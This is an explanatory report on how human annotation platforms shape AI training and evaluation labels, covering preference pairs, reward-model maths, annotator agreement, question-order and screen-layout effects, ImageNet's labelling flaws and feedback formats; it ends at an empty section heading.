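# How Human Annotation Platforms Shape the Labels Used to Train and Evaluate AI

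## What an annotation platform does, from raw item to finished label

An annotation platform is software that people use to label data for artificial intelligence (AI). An annotator reads a text, looks at an image or compares two chatbot answers, and enters a judgment. Developers train models on these judgments and score finished models against them, so a flaw in how a platform collects judgments can affect both the model and the test that should catch the flaw. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) sort the work into labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (choosing the better of two AI answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). An item is whatever the annotator has to judge, from a single sentence to a long log of actions.

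Crowdsourcing, in which many people do short online tasks for small payments, spread through the field in the early 2010s, and companies still send a good deal of annotation to low-wage workers in poorer countries. A better-paid market has also developed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which place programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists with AI companies at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature.

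One annotator, a former journalist identified by the pseudonym Katya, began her first project by writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. She then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose AI she was training. On her next project, she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

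Annotators also judge the work of AI agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions to finish a task. The item they label is a trace, a log of the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the results they returned. The guide to agent traces from Potato, an open-source annotation platform, uses the example of a seven-step trace from an agent asked to book a flight from New York to London. An annotator can judge whether the whole run was successful, efficient and safe, mark each tool call right or wrong, highlight claims that have no evidence in the trace, or choose which of two agents did better. In a workflow from the makers of Label Studio, another platform, engineers collect traces in their own debugging tools, and subject specialists then judge them on the annotation platform.

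### Where the choices sit in the software

Whoever sets up an annotation project makes four choices that can affect the labels: the wording and order of the questions, how many people see each item, when the interface calls a machine-learning model, and which stored information annotators can see. In current software, each choice is a setting in a configuration file or menu.

*Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) presents a version of the Potato annotation platform with 39 types of task across text, audio, images and video, and the platform's documentation now lists 61. A researcher describes the whole project in a text file, without programming, and can share the file so that others can run the same screens. The platform reads agent traces in common formats and lets annotators work with a live agent as it chats, browses or writes code. In one workflow, a single person labels a dataset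 with a large language model. The person refines the model's prompt, the software selects items on which the model is uncertain, and the model gradually takes on more of the labelling.

On the annotation platform Argilla, the texts to be labelled appear on screen in the order in which the project's code lists them, according to *Dataset management*, a page of the platform's manual. After the project goes live, its creator can still reword a question or reorder the answer options, but cannot replace the options. Such an edit changes the instrument, which is everything the annotator sees while labelling (instructions, screens, questions and options), so answers from before and after the edit come from two different instruments.

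The other choices are also explicit settings. Potato's *Task Assignment* gives a default overlap of three, meaning that three different annotators label each item, while Hugging Face's course on Argilla gives a default of one. Potato can also assign items by active learning, in which a model picks what people label next. A fourth platform, Prodigy, can update a model with annotators' answers while they work, according to its *Annotation interfaces*. Argilla's `visible_for_annotators` setting lets a project's author choose whether annotators see each stored fact.

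If nobody thinks about a decision, the default takes effect. Harvey and colleagues listed such decisions using 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had run or worked on annotation projects. They found that many of the decisions never appear in published studies, and that some teams do not regard them as decisions.

### One preference pair, step by step

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give better household advice. It takes a question that a user might ask, has its current model answer twice, and puts both answers before annotators, who say which they prefer. The two answers, together with the recorded choice, make a preference pair. The record, which is the stored entry for one item, could look like this after the first annotator has answered:

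| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | My sourdough starter smells of acetone. Should I throw it away? | On screen |
| Answer A | No. It has run out of food. Feed it twice a day and the smell should go within a few days. | On screen |
| Answer B | An acetone smell can have several causes, among them hunger, warmth and age. If you are unsure, the safest course is to discard the starter and begin again. | On screen |
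| Item number | pair_0412 | Stored, unseen |
| Source model | Checkpoint 7, both answers | Stored, unseen |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B | Stored, unseen |
| Batch | Week 3 of 6 | Stored, unseen |
| Annotator | No. 18 | Added by the annotator's work |
| Time | 2 November, 10:41; 74 seconds | Added by the annotator's work |
| Choice | A slightly better | Added by the annotator's work |

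Metadata are facts that describe an item or an answer but aren't part of what the annotator judges. They include the checkpoint that produced an answer, which is a version of the model saved at some point in its training, and the temperature, which sets how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it, so the buyer needs to know which checkpoint produced each answer. Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, over about six weeks in a typical contract, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches.

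The pair enters the platform as an entry in a data file. In an older version of Potato, for instance, the configuration names the fields that hold the identifier and the text, according to Potato's *Data Formats*. By this point somebody has already made decisions about the content. Harvey and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had to prepare websites' terms of service so that crowdworkers could rate their clarity. Stripping out the formatting code risked losing bold type and font sizes, which affect clarity, but leaving it in risked making the text hard to read. Another researcher had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, and her team struggled to decide whether to code each sentence or each exchange. They chose the exchange because it would raise agreement between coders. As a result, a claim that a lawyer repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although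 repetition helps make such a claim persuasive.

Next, the platform assigns the pair to annotators, at random unless the project's author has chosen otherwise. In this example, three people get it. Each sees the prompt, the two answers and the question about them. The item can also carry fields that annotators don't see. Prodigy, for example, passes any additional field through unchanged and shows it to the annotator only if the interface has a place for it.

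When an annotator submits an answer, the platform adds fields to the record. HumanSignal's *Label Studio Task Format* lists fields for who answered, when, how many seconds it took, and whether the annotator skipped the item. In the sample record, annotator 10 spent 4.288 seconds drawing a box on an image, and a separate list holds boxes that two versions of a model proposed for the same image. Label Studio keeps all the answers to an item under that item, while Prodigy exports one line per answer. In an example from Prodigy's support forum, two annotators accept the same label for the same sentence six seconds apart, so the file contains the sentence twice. Reporting the number of lines in such a file as the size of the dataset can therefore count the same item more than once.

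Once the pair has three answers, it is complete, and a platform such as Argilla removes it from everyone's queue. Aggregation then turns the answers into the label that people will use. If the answers are A, A and B, the simplest rule, a majority vote, gives the label A. A team can also keep the two-to-one split as a soft label. Three of the ten interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but that they still needed a single label because the next stage of their work couldn't use anything else.

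The export contains much less than the record. For training, it usually contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It tends to leave out how strong the preference was, so Annotator 18's view that A was only slightly better is likely to be lost. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary choice. If the company puts the pair into a test set instead, A becomes the correct answer, and a model under evaluation loses a point for preferring B.

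### From the label to the trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage uses far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead of annotators. Anything the reward model learned from the annotators' labels, good or bad, therefore affects how the language model is trained.

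A reward model is usually a language model with a small additional layer that outputs the score. Preference pairs contain no scores, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Suppose the reward model currently gives the short sourdough answer (A) 1.5 and the cautious one (B) 0.5. The gap is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%.

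Training compares this prediction with the exported label using a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the other choice. A label of A therefore pushes the scores towards A with a strength of 0.27, while a label of B pushes them towards B with a strength of 0.73. When the reward model already favours the correct choice this strongly, a mistaken label pushes almost three times as hard as a correct one.

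When many annotators make the same comparison, the pushes cancel out where the predicted probability equals the share who chose A. In the ideal case, the gap in scores therefore settles at log(share for A / share for B). The reward model reproduces the proportions in the annotators' choices, and the formula doesn't distinguish a preference they hold from one that the screen introduced. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the chosen one merely less wrong.

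### Agreement

No one has the true label for the sourdough pair, and if true labels were available for every item, annotators wouldn't be needed. Teams therefore tend to look at agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same answer. Harvey and colleagues found that agreement is the main signal of quality for most teams, partly because it is easy to calculate and partly because reviewers expect to see it. They add that agreement may not mean much for preferences, since two careful people may like different things.

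Raw agreement misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Take two annotators who check the same 100 chatbot answers for harmful content. Each calls 10 of them harmful, and never the same ones. They still agree on the 80 answers that neither flagged, and 80% sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

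If each annotator flagged a random 10% of the answers, both would flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.80 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82), or -0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two did slightly worse than chance. If eight of the ten answers each annotator flagged had been the same, raw agreement would have been 96% and kappa 0.78.

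Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to items that some of them skipped, and to rating scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Potato calculates kappa for categories and alpha for rating scales. A review that Harvey and colleagues cite counted 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent. Researchers have not settled what value is good enough for any of these measures.

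### Random and systematic error

Annotators can agree on a wrong label because they all misread a concept in the same way or resolve an unclear instruction with the same guess. This is the main reason Harvey and colleagues want teams to treat annotation as measurement. Under that approach, a team defines the concept, builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument, and then questions the reliability and validity of the results. Agreement among annotators is evidence about reliability, which is whether a repeat would give the same answer, but not about validity, which is whether the answer captures the concept at all.

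Annotators' mistakes can be random or systematic. Random errors differ between annotators. For example, one may skim answer B, while another hits the wrong key late in a shift. Systematic errors come from the instrument and affect everyone who uses it.

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer the short sourdough answer (A), but a fifth of the submitted judgments are effectively coin tosses. The share for A drops to 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the individual judgments learns a gap of about 1.5 instead of 2.2. The preference is weaker but still favors A, and a majority vote among enough annotators would recover it.

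Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and careful annotators would split evenly between them. Because the instructions describe good answers as "complete", a fifth of the choices go to the longer answer regardless of its content. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), and the reward model learns to score it 0.4 higher when the scores should be equal. Adding a thousand annotators would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Taking their majority vote would make the bias worse, because the longer answer would almost always win. The bias would also raise agreement between two annotators slightly, from 50% to 52%.

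Low agreement has several causes too, and the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five, any of which could affect the sourdough pair. An annotator may fail to follow the instructions (error in the narrow sense). The instructions may not settle whether caution counts as helpful (ambiguity). Perhaps nobody can tell which advice is better without knowing whether the starter has mould on it, which the prompt leaves out (impossibility). People differ on whether they like blunt answers (subjectivity). Or an annotator may have pasted the pair into a chatbot and submitted its choice, which is not a human preference even if it looks sensible (identity).

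Retraining or removing annotators helps with error but does little for ambiguity. Research that Harvey and colleagues cite describes managers who confused the two. They took widespread disagreement for carelessness, rejected the answers of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay for them. The framework is based on a literature review and ten interviews, all with researchers in North America, so it doesn't show how common each source of disagreement is. It does offer inexpensive ways to tell them apart. A "cannot be judged" option lets annotators flag impossible items. Giving an annotator the same item again some weeks later helps to separate a settled personal view, which should stay the same, from a slip or a guess, which often changes. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing report such a repeat check.

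Repeating a question on the same screen cannot expose a systematic error, because the screen biases the annotator the same way each time. To find the error, a team has to compare the labels with evidence from another source, or change one feature of the screen, show the two versions to comparable groups of annotators, and see whether the labels differ.

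## How the order and layout of questions change the answers

Small changes to a survey question can change the answers. For example, asking people whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television gets different answers from asking whether it should allow them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether annotation works the same way. They kept the items and definitions fixed, changed only how the screens arranged two questions, and compared the labels.

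The items were 3,000 English-language tweets from an earlier research collection. One question asked whether a tweet contained hate speech, which the instructions defined as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to humiliate its members. The other asked about offensive language, meaning language that some people would find highly offensive but that is not hate speech. A tweet could contain both. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in every design.

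| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

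Annotators who saw the hate-speech and offensive-language labels on one screen used each label less often than annotators with any other design. Giving each question its own screen raised the share of offensive-language labels by about seven percentage points. The highest share of hate-speech labels in any design was a quarter larger than the lowest, a difference of about 600 answers out of the roughly 9,000 collected with each design. These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary data, because earlier annotators had disagreed on almost two thirds of the tweets, and screen layout is more likely to change an annotator's answer when a tweet is borderline.

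Kern and colleagues also took the majority answer for each tweet under each design and compared the designs in pairs, using Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, and the one-screen design agreed least with the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Each design had its own annotators, so these figures also reflect ordinary differences between people. Kern and colleagues didn't run any design twice with new annotators, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement would have appeared even with the same design.

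### From the screen to the model

Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of the collection method on both the labels and the models that learn from them. To measure the effect on models, they trained BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, on the answers from each design. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, kept all three answers to each tweet, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

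The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of tweets with a label that the model detects and the share of tweets without it that the model correctly leaves unlabeled. Guessing scores 0.5. On a test set that pooled the answers from all five designs, the model trained on one-screen answers scored 0.772 for offensive language, while the other four scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. These differences are modest, but the models' individual predictions differed more clearly. On offensive language, the four models trained on split-question data agreed closely with one another (alpha between 0.86 and 0.90), but the one-screen model agreed with them much less (0.68 to 0.75).

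Models did no better on test data from their own design than on data from the others, as they should have if each had learned patterns specific to its own design. The design used to collect the test answers had a more visible effect. When those answers came from the one-screen design, models scored below average on offensive language but did best on hate speech. A model's score can therefore rise or fall because of the design that the test's annotators used. Some designs may collect noisier answers, which would hurt as both training data and test data. That would fit both results, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The size of the effect may also be different in today's much larger models, since BERT has about 110 million parameters.

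### Settling for a good-enough answer

Answering a survey question carefully involves understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and matching that judgment to one of the options. Many people skip some of this work and choose the first acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that annotators do the same. Eye-tracking studies of surveys have found that people don't read every option when asked to select all that apply. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option makes them consider every one.

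This could explain the low rates on the one-screen design, where an annotator could tick one label and move on. Kern and colleagues offer two other explanations. Hate speech was the first option, so its position may have affected the answers. Annotators who see two related labels side by side may also focus on the difference and treat the labels as alternatives. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the options in reverse order.

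It is harder to say whether the extra labels are better. Eckman and colleagues treat the comparison as a clear case of split questions improving training data, but Kern and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, conclude that none of the five designs is clearly superior. Kern and colleagues' more cautious conclusion seems right. The one-screen model scored marginally higher than the model from the hate-speech-first screens on another measure of performance for hate speech, the area under the ROC curve (0.806 against 0.803). Yes/no questions can also bias the labels, since some people tend to say yes whatever the question. There is no independent record of which tweets were hateful, so a higher rate could mean that annotators missed less or that they over-labelled.

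Satisficing is also a reason to put definitions in the question itself, as Eckman and colleagues recommend. Survey respondents often skip instructions and rarely click on a definition, especially if they think they already know the concept. Eckman and colleagues note that the labeling screen for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, kept additional information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups.

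The evidence so far suggests that a "don't know" button does little to encourage satisficing. In an experiment that offered the button to half of the annotators, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

### When one answer saves a screen

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, reported that experiment, an earlier study of the same two concepts. According to Kern and colleagues' summary, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions shared a screen.

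The designs behind the 7.3-point gap differed both in question order and in which answers led to a second question, so order alone may not explain the gap. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), a presentation of the experiment by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, describes the designs. Each of the 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets. When the hate-speech question came first, annotators saw the offensive-language question only if they answered "no". When the offensive-language question came first, they saw the hate-speech question only if they answered "yes".

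In both versions, one answer let the annotator skip a screen, and annotators tended towards that answer. More tweets were labelled hate speech when "yes" to hate speech was the shorter route, and more got neither label when "no" to offensive language was. Annotators could give a tweet only one of the two labels in this experiment, so the published shares can be added. Annotators put 82.0% of tweets in one category or the other with hate speech first (46.6% + 35.4%) and 81.3% with a single screen, but only 73.1% with offensive language first (39.3% + 33.8%).

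Survey researchers call this behaviour motivated misreporting and have documented it in interviews, where some respondents start to say "no" once they learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. The 2022 experiment can't prove that annotators did this, because the first question may have changed how they understood the second. In one version, an annotator who thought a tweet hateful but not "offensive" also never reached the hate-speech question. Still, when Kern and colleagues later asked both questions about every tweet, reversing the order changed the hate-speech share by only 1.4 points. The two experiments used different sets of tweets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making the second question depend on the first answer caused much of the original gap.

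Conditional questions are common in more complicated annotation work. Suppose a form for grading AI agents asks whether the agent did anything unsafe, and a "yes" opens further questions about which step was unsafe, how severe it was and why. If 10% of the logs contain an unsafe step and annotators mark a fifth of those as safe to save time, the recorded rate falls to 8%. Checking agreement between annotators would probably not reveal the problem, because most answers would be "no" anyway. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports the related result that annotators checking suggested answers corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

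A designer can reduce the incentive to answer "no" by making both routes equally long, for instance by asking for a short reason after a "no" as well. The designer can also ask the screening question about all the items before opening any follow-ups, so that annotators can't learn during screening that a "yes" leads to more questions.

### The item before

Earlier items can also affect an answer. In the 2022 experiment, annotators called a group of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time when milder tweets came first, and 33% of the time when worse ones came first. This is a contrast effect, in which an item looks milder next to an extreme one. The 18-point gap is larger than any difference between Kern and colleagues' five screens, although the presentation describes it only as some evidence of an order effect.

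*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a similar experience from an annotator who was scoring texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing datasets with a simple equation:

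current answer = b0 + b1 × previous answer + b2 × correct answer + noise

Here the correct answer is an expert's label or, for translations, the average of many workers' scores. If annotators judge each item on its own, b1 should be zero. For yes/no tasks, Mathur and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a "true" answer in the same way. One task asked workers whether one sentence followed from another, and a second asked which of two events came first. Among competent workers, b1 was -0.17 in the first task and -0.57 in the second. The second figure means that the odds of answering "true" were about 43% lower after a "true" than after a "false". Workers may have expected the answers to alternate, like gamblers who think red is due after a run of black, or they may have been contrasting neighbouring items.

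When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point sliding scale, the effect went the other way, and a good translation raised the score of the next one, perhaps because workers used their last rating as a starting point. Scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a top-third translation than after a bottom-third one, a difference that Mathur and colleagues think could change the ranking of competing systems. In a fourth task, rating headlines for emotions, they found no reliable effect among the better workers. Workers gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, so the influence may have had time to fade.

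The effect can go in either direction, so a team can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. The team would have to measure the effect's direction and size in its own task.

### Position in the session

Answers can also drift over a session, regardless of the neighbouring items. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and colleagues found that annotators became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labelled more tweets. The effect was small but statistically significant, and the researchers could not tell whether annotators had grown tired, bored or used to the material.

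The results from Kern and colleagues' two-pass designs fit this pattern. Annotators went through all their tweets for one label, then went through them again for the other, and each label was more common when it came first. The rate of offensive-language labels was 59.0% in a first pass and 54.4% in a second, while the rate of hate-speech labels was 33.5% in a first pass and 31.8% in a second. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

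*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Agreement between them, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The figure for the whole project was 0.76, which would normally count as excellent but does not show the decline.

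The students also got faster, with the median time between answers dropping from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But their speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off, so a warning based on speed alone would have come three batches too early. The students also did not spend less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

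Abdulmumin and colleagues looked at runs of identical answers as another sign of inattention. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 answers in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. The researchers describe this as labelling on autopilot. But if labels were drawn at random in the proportions of the finished dataset (about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), two neighbouring labels would match 38% of the time, and the average run would be 1/(1 - 0.38), or about 1.6. The late runs are only a little longer than that. The students may have stopped thinking about each tweet, but using "neutral" more often would also have produced longer runs.

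The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time are in a similar state of mind, and they recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. However, the early batches had the shortest gaps and the freshest annotators, while the later ones overlapped with university tests and deadlines. The platform didn't show the students one another's labels, but those who reached the same tweet in the same minute might have been sitting together and talking. Their near-perfect agreement may therefore be a sign that the answers were not independent.

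People can also get faster because they have learned the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified manipulation techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. The average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and the labels did not get worse. Agreement was almost unchanged overall (0.319 before, 0.327 after) and rose slightly among psychologists and communication experts. A language model given 30 labelled examples scored 0.521 on the main set of texts when the examples had the earlier labels and 0.536 when they had the later ones. These gains are small, and practice may not explain all of them, because the annotators had a group session to clear up misunderstandings after the first round. The annotators also found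 the final round more demanding than the first.

### ImageNet

The order of steps in a workflow can determine a label before an annotator sees the item. The best-known case is ImageNet, an image collection whose standard version sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), accuracy on its validation set is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

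ImageNet's creators started from a class name, searched for images that might match it, and asked crowdworkers to confirm which ones did, rather than to name what they saw. A photograph might show a desk with a keyboard, a lamp and a coffee mug. If a search for "coffee mug" found it, a careful worker would confirm that it contains a mug, and "coffee mug" would become the only label counted as correct. If a search for "lamp" had found it, the same worker would have confirmed the lamp. A model that later answered "keyboard" would get no credit. Even if the workers all agreed and made no mistakes, the label would depend on which search found the picture.

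In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found that such choices introduced biases into the dataset that leading models exploit. To recover the missing alternatives, they kept the confirmation question but asked it about several classes per image. Workers saw grids of 48 images and picked those that contained a named object. Each of the study's 10,000 images appeared in one grid for every plausible label, and nine workers saw each grid. This gave a count, for each image and label, of how many workers thought the label applied. If eight workers confirm the mug and eight confirm the lamp, the official label is only one of two good answers.

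Later corrections have the same limit. In a relabelling project called ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed for each image, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) notes that this method can miss an error if no model proposed the right class. The paper also traces ImageNet's errors into ImageNet-Hard, a newer test of 10,980 difficult images, half of them from ImageNet. ReaL's raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the ImageNet-Hard images that could be matched, compared with 6% across ImageNet's validation set. A mislabelled image looks difficult because models' answers don't match its label, so a search for hard images also collects mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for errors in the automated checks. The confirmation question doesn't explain all of ImageNet's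 errors, since some of the dataset's classes also overlap.

### Remedies

Shuffling the items is the easiest remedy, but each worker needs a different random order. In the datasets that Mathur and colleagues studied, the creators shuffled the items once and showed every worker the same sequence. Averaging the scores of 15 workers therefore still left a gap of 0.12 standard deviations between translations that followed good ones and those that followed bad ones, down from 0.18 for a single worker. With separate orders, the effects of the preceding translations would differ between workers and tend to cancel out.

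Randomizing the order cancels out order effects only slowly when few people see each item. Suppose half of all annotators see a borderline tweet after mild ones and half see it after severe ones. With three annotators per tweet, all three will have seen the same kind of tweets beforehand in a quarter of cases. Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which the model sets the order.

Counterbalancing shows each order to an equal number of annotators, instead of leaving the split to chance. It suits cases with only a few possible orders, such as two questions or two answers side by side. Many teams randomise the order even in these cases. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, had annotators compare pairs of reports, and randomised both the sequence of pairs and which report appeared on the left.

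Neither method shows which order gives more accurate labels. If half the annotators in the 2022 experiment had seen the hate-speech question first and half had seen it second, the pooled share of hate speech would have been about 43%. That is the midpoint of 46.6% and 39.3%, and there is no reason to think it is more accurate than either figure. Randomisation does let a team measure the effect of question order, as long as the platform stores the order each annotator saw. A team that finds a seven-point gap then knows that its definition is loose enough for question order to affect the labels, and can rewrite the definition or compare the labels with outside evidence. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the design in test sets as well as training data, so that a model's score doesn't depend on a single screen design.

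There is stronger evidence that split screens change the answers than that they improve them, and they double the number of screens. They make the most sense when a missed label does more harm than a false alarm, as in a first pass for dangerous content that someone will review again.

Shorter sessions should limit fatigue, and they spread the work over more people. Eckman, Beck and colleagues favour spreading the work because annotators' individual habits explained about 3% of the variation in their labels, and a model can learn those habits if a few people do most of the labelling. But among Mathur and colleagues' good workers, the influence of the previous translation was strongest in the first third of a 100-item task (b1 of 0.044) and weakest in the last (0.015), probably because people were still working out how to use the scale at the start. Cutting sessions to a third of the length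 would therefore leave only the answers most influenced by the previous translation. Starting with a few practice items that the team later discards would help. For projects that last weeks, Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest repeating a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch. Since the items stay the same, a change in the answers means the annotators have drifted.

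## Ratings, comparisons and other ways of asking for feedback on AI answers

An annotator who rates a chatbot's answer five out of seven produces different data from one who prefers the same answer to another. Platforms use six main formats to collect feedback on AI answers, and each limits what a reward model can learn, even from a careful annotator.

| Format | What it records | What it loses | What a reward model can learn |
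|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A number for one answer | Whether a 5 means the same to everyone | To predict the number |
| Choice between two | The preferred answer | Whether either answer is any good | The gap between two scores |
| Ranking | An order of several answers | How far apart neighbours are | The gaps between all pairs in the list |
| Rubric | A score for each criterion | Anything not on the list | A separate score for each criterion |
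| Marked errors | The faulty passages | Omissions and the overall impression | Which passages make an answer worse |
| Thumbs up or down | A click from a user who chose to react | The reason, and the views of those who didn't click | How likely a click is to be positive |

*DxHF* (2025), by Shi, Cheng and colleagues, describes how the annotators for InstructGPT used both ratings and rankings. On one page they rated an answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and added further labels, and on another they ranked all the answers to a prompt.

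A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the number an annotator would give, usually by reducing the squared difference between its own score and the annotator's. But people use scales differently. For example, a strict annotator might give the short sourdough answer (A) a 5 and the cautious one (B) a 4, while a lenient annotator would give them 7 and 6. Both prefer A, but if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, B scores higher, 6 to 5. Subtracting each annotator's average score from their ratings helps if everyone has rated enough answers of similar quality.

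Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids the problem of some being stricter than others, because a strict annotator is strict about both answers. But the choice doesn't show how good either answer is. Annotators also compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether the best answer about sourdough is better than the best answer about tax. Some interfaces add buttons for "can't tell" and for a tie, which can count in training as half a vote for each answer.

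Ranking several answers produces many pairwise comparisons at once. According to Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A list of K answers contains K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Many of the 36 results follow from the others, since anyone can sort nine answers with at most 19 well-chosen comparisons. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If an annotator puts the best of nine answers last, eight pairs are wrong. InstructGPT's developers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step, which reduced overfitting.

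With a rubric, annotators score each criterion separately. Suppose answer A gets 5 for usefulness and 3 for caution, while answer B gets 3 and 5. If usefulness carries 60% of the weight, A wins by 4.2 to 3.8, and if caution carries 60%, B wins by the same margin. When annotators just pick the better answer, they do this weighing in their heads and nobody records how. With a rubric, the developers set the weights and can change them later without collecting new labels.

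When annotators highlight the errors in an answer, a reward model can learn which parts are wrong instead of treating the whole text as equally at fault. But annotators can't highlight omissions, such as a warning the answer should have included.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the cheapest feedback because users give them for free, but only some users click. Suppose 1,000 people see a flattering answer, which 300 like and 700 dislike. If 10% of those who like it click thumbs up and 1% of those who dislike it click thumbs down, the answer gets 30 positive clicks and 7 negative ones. So 81% of the clicks are positive, even though 70% of the people who saw the answer disliked it.

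### When formats disagree

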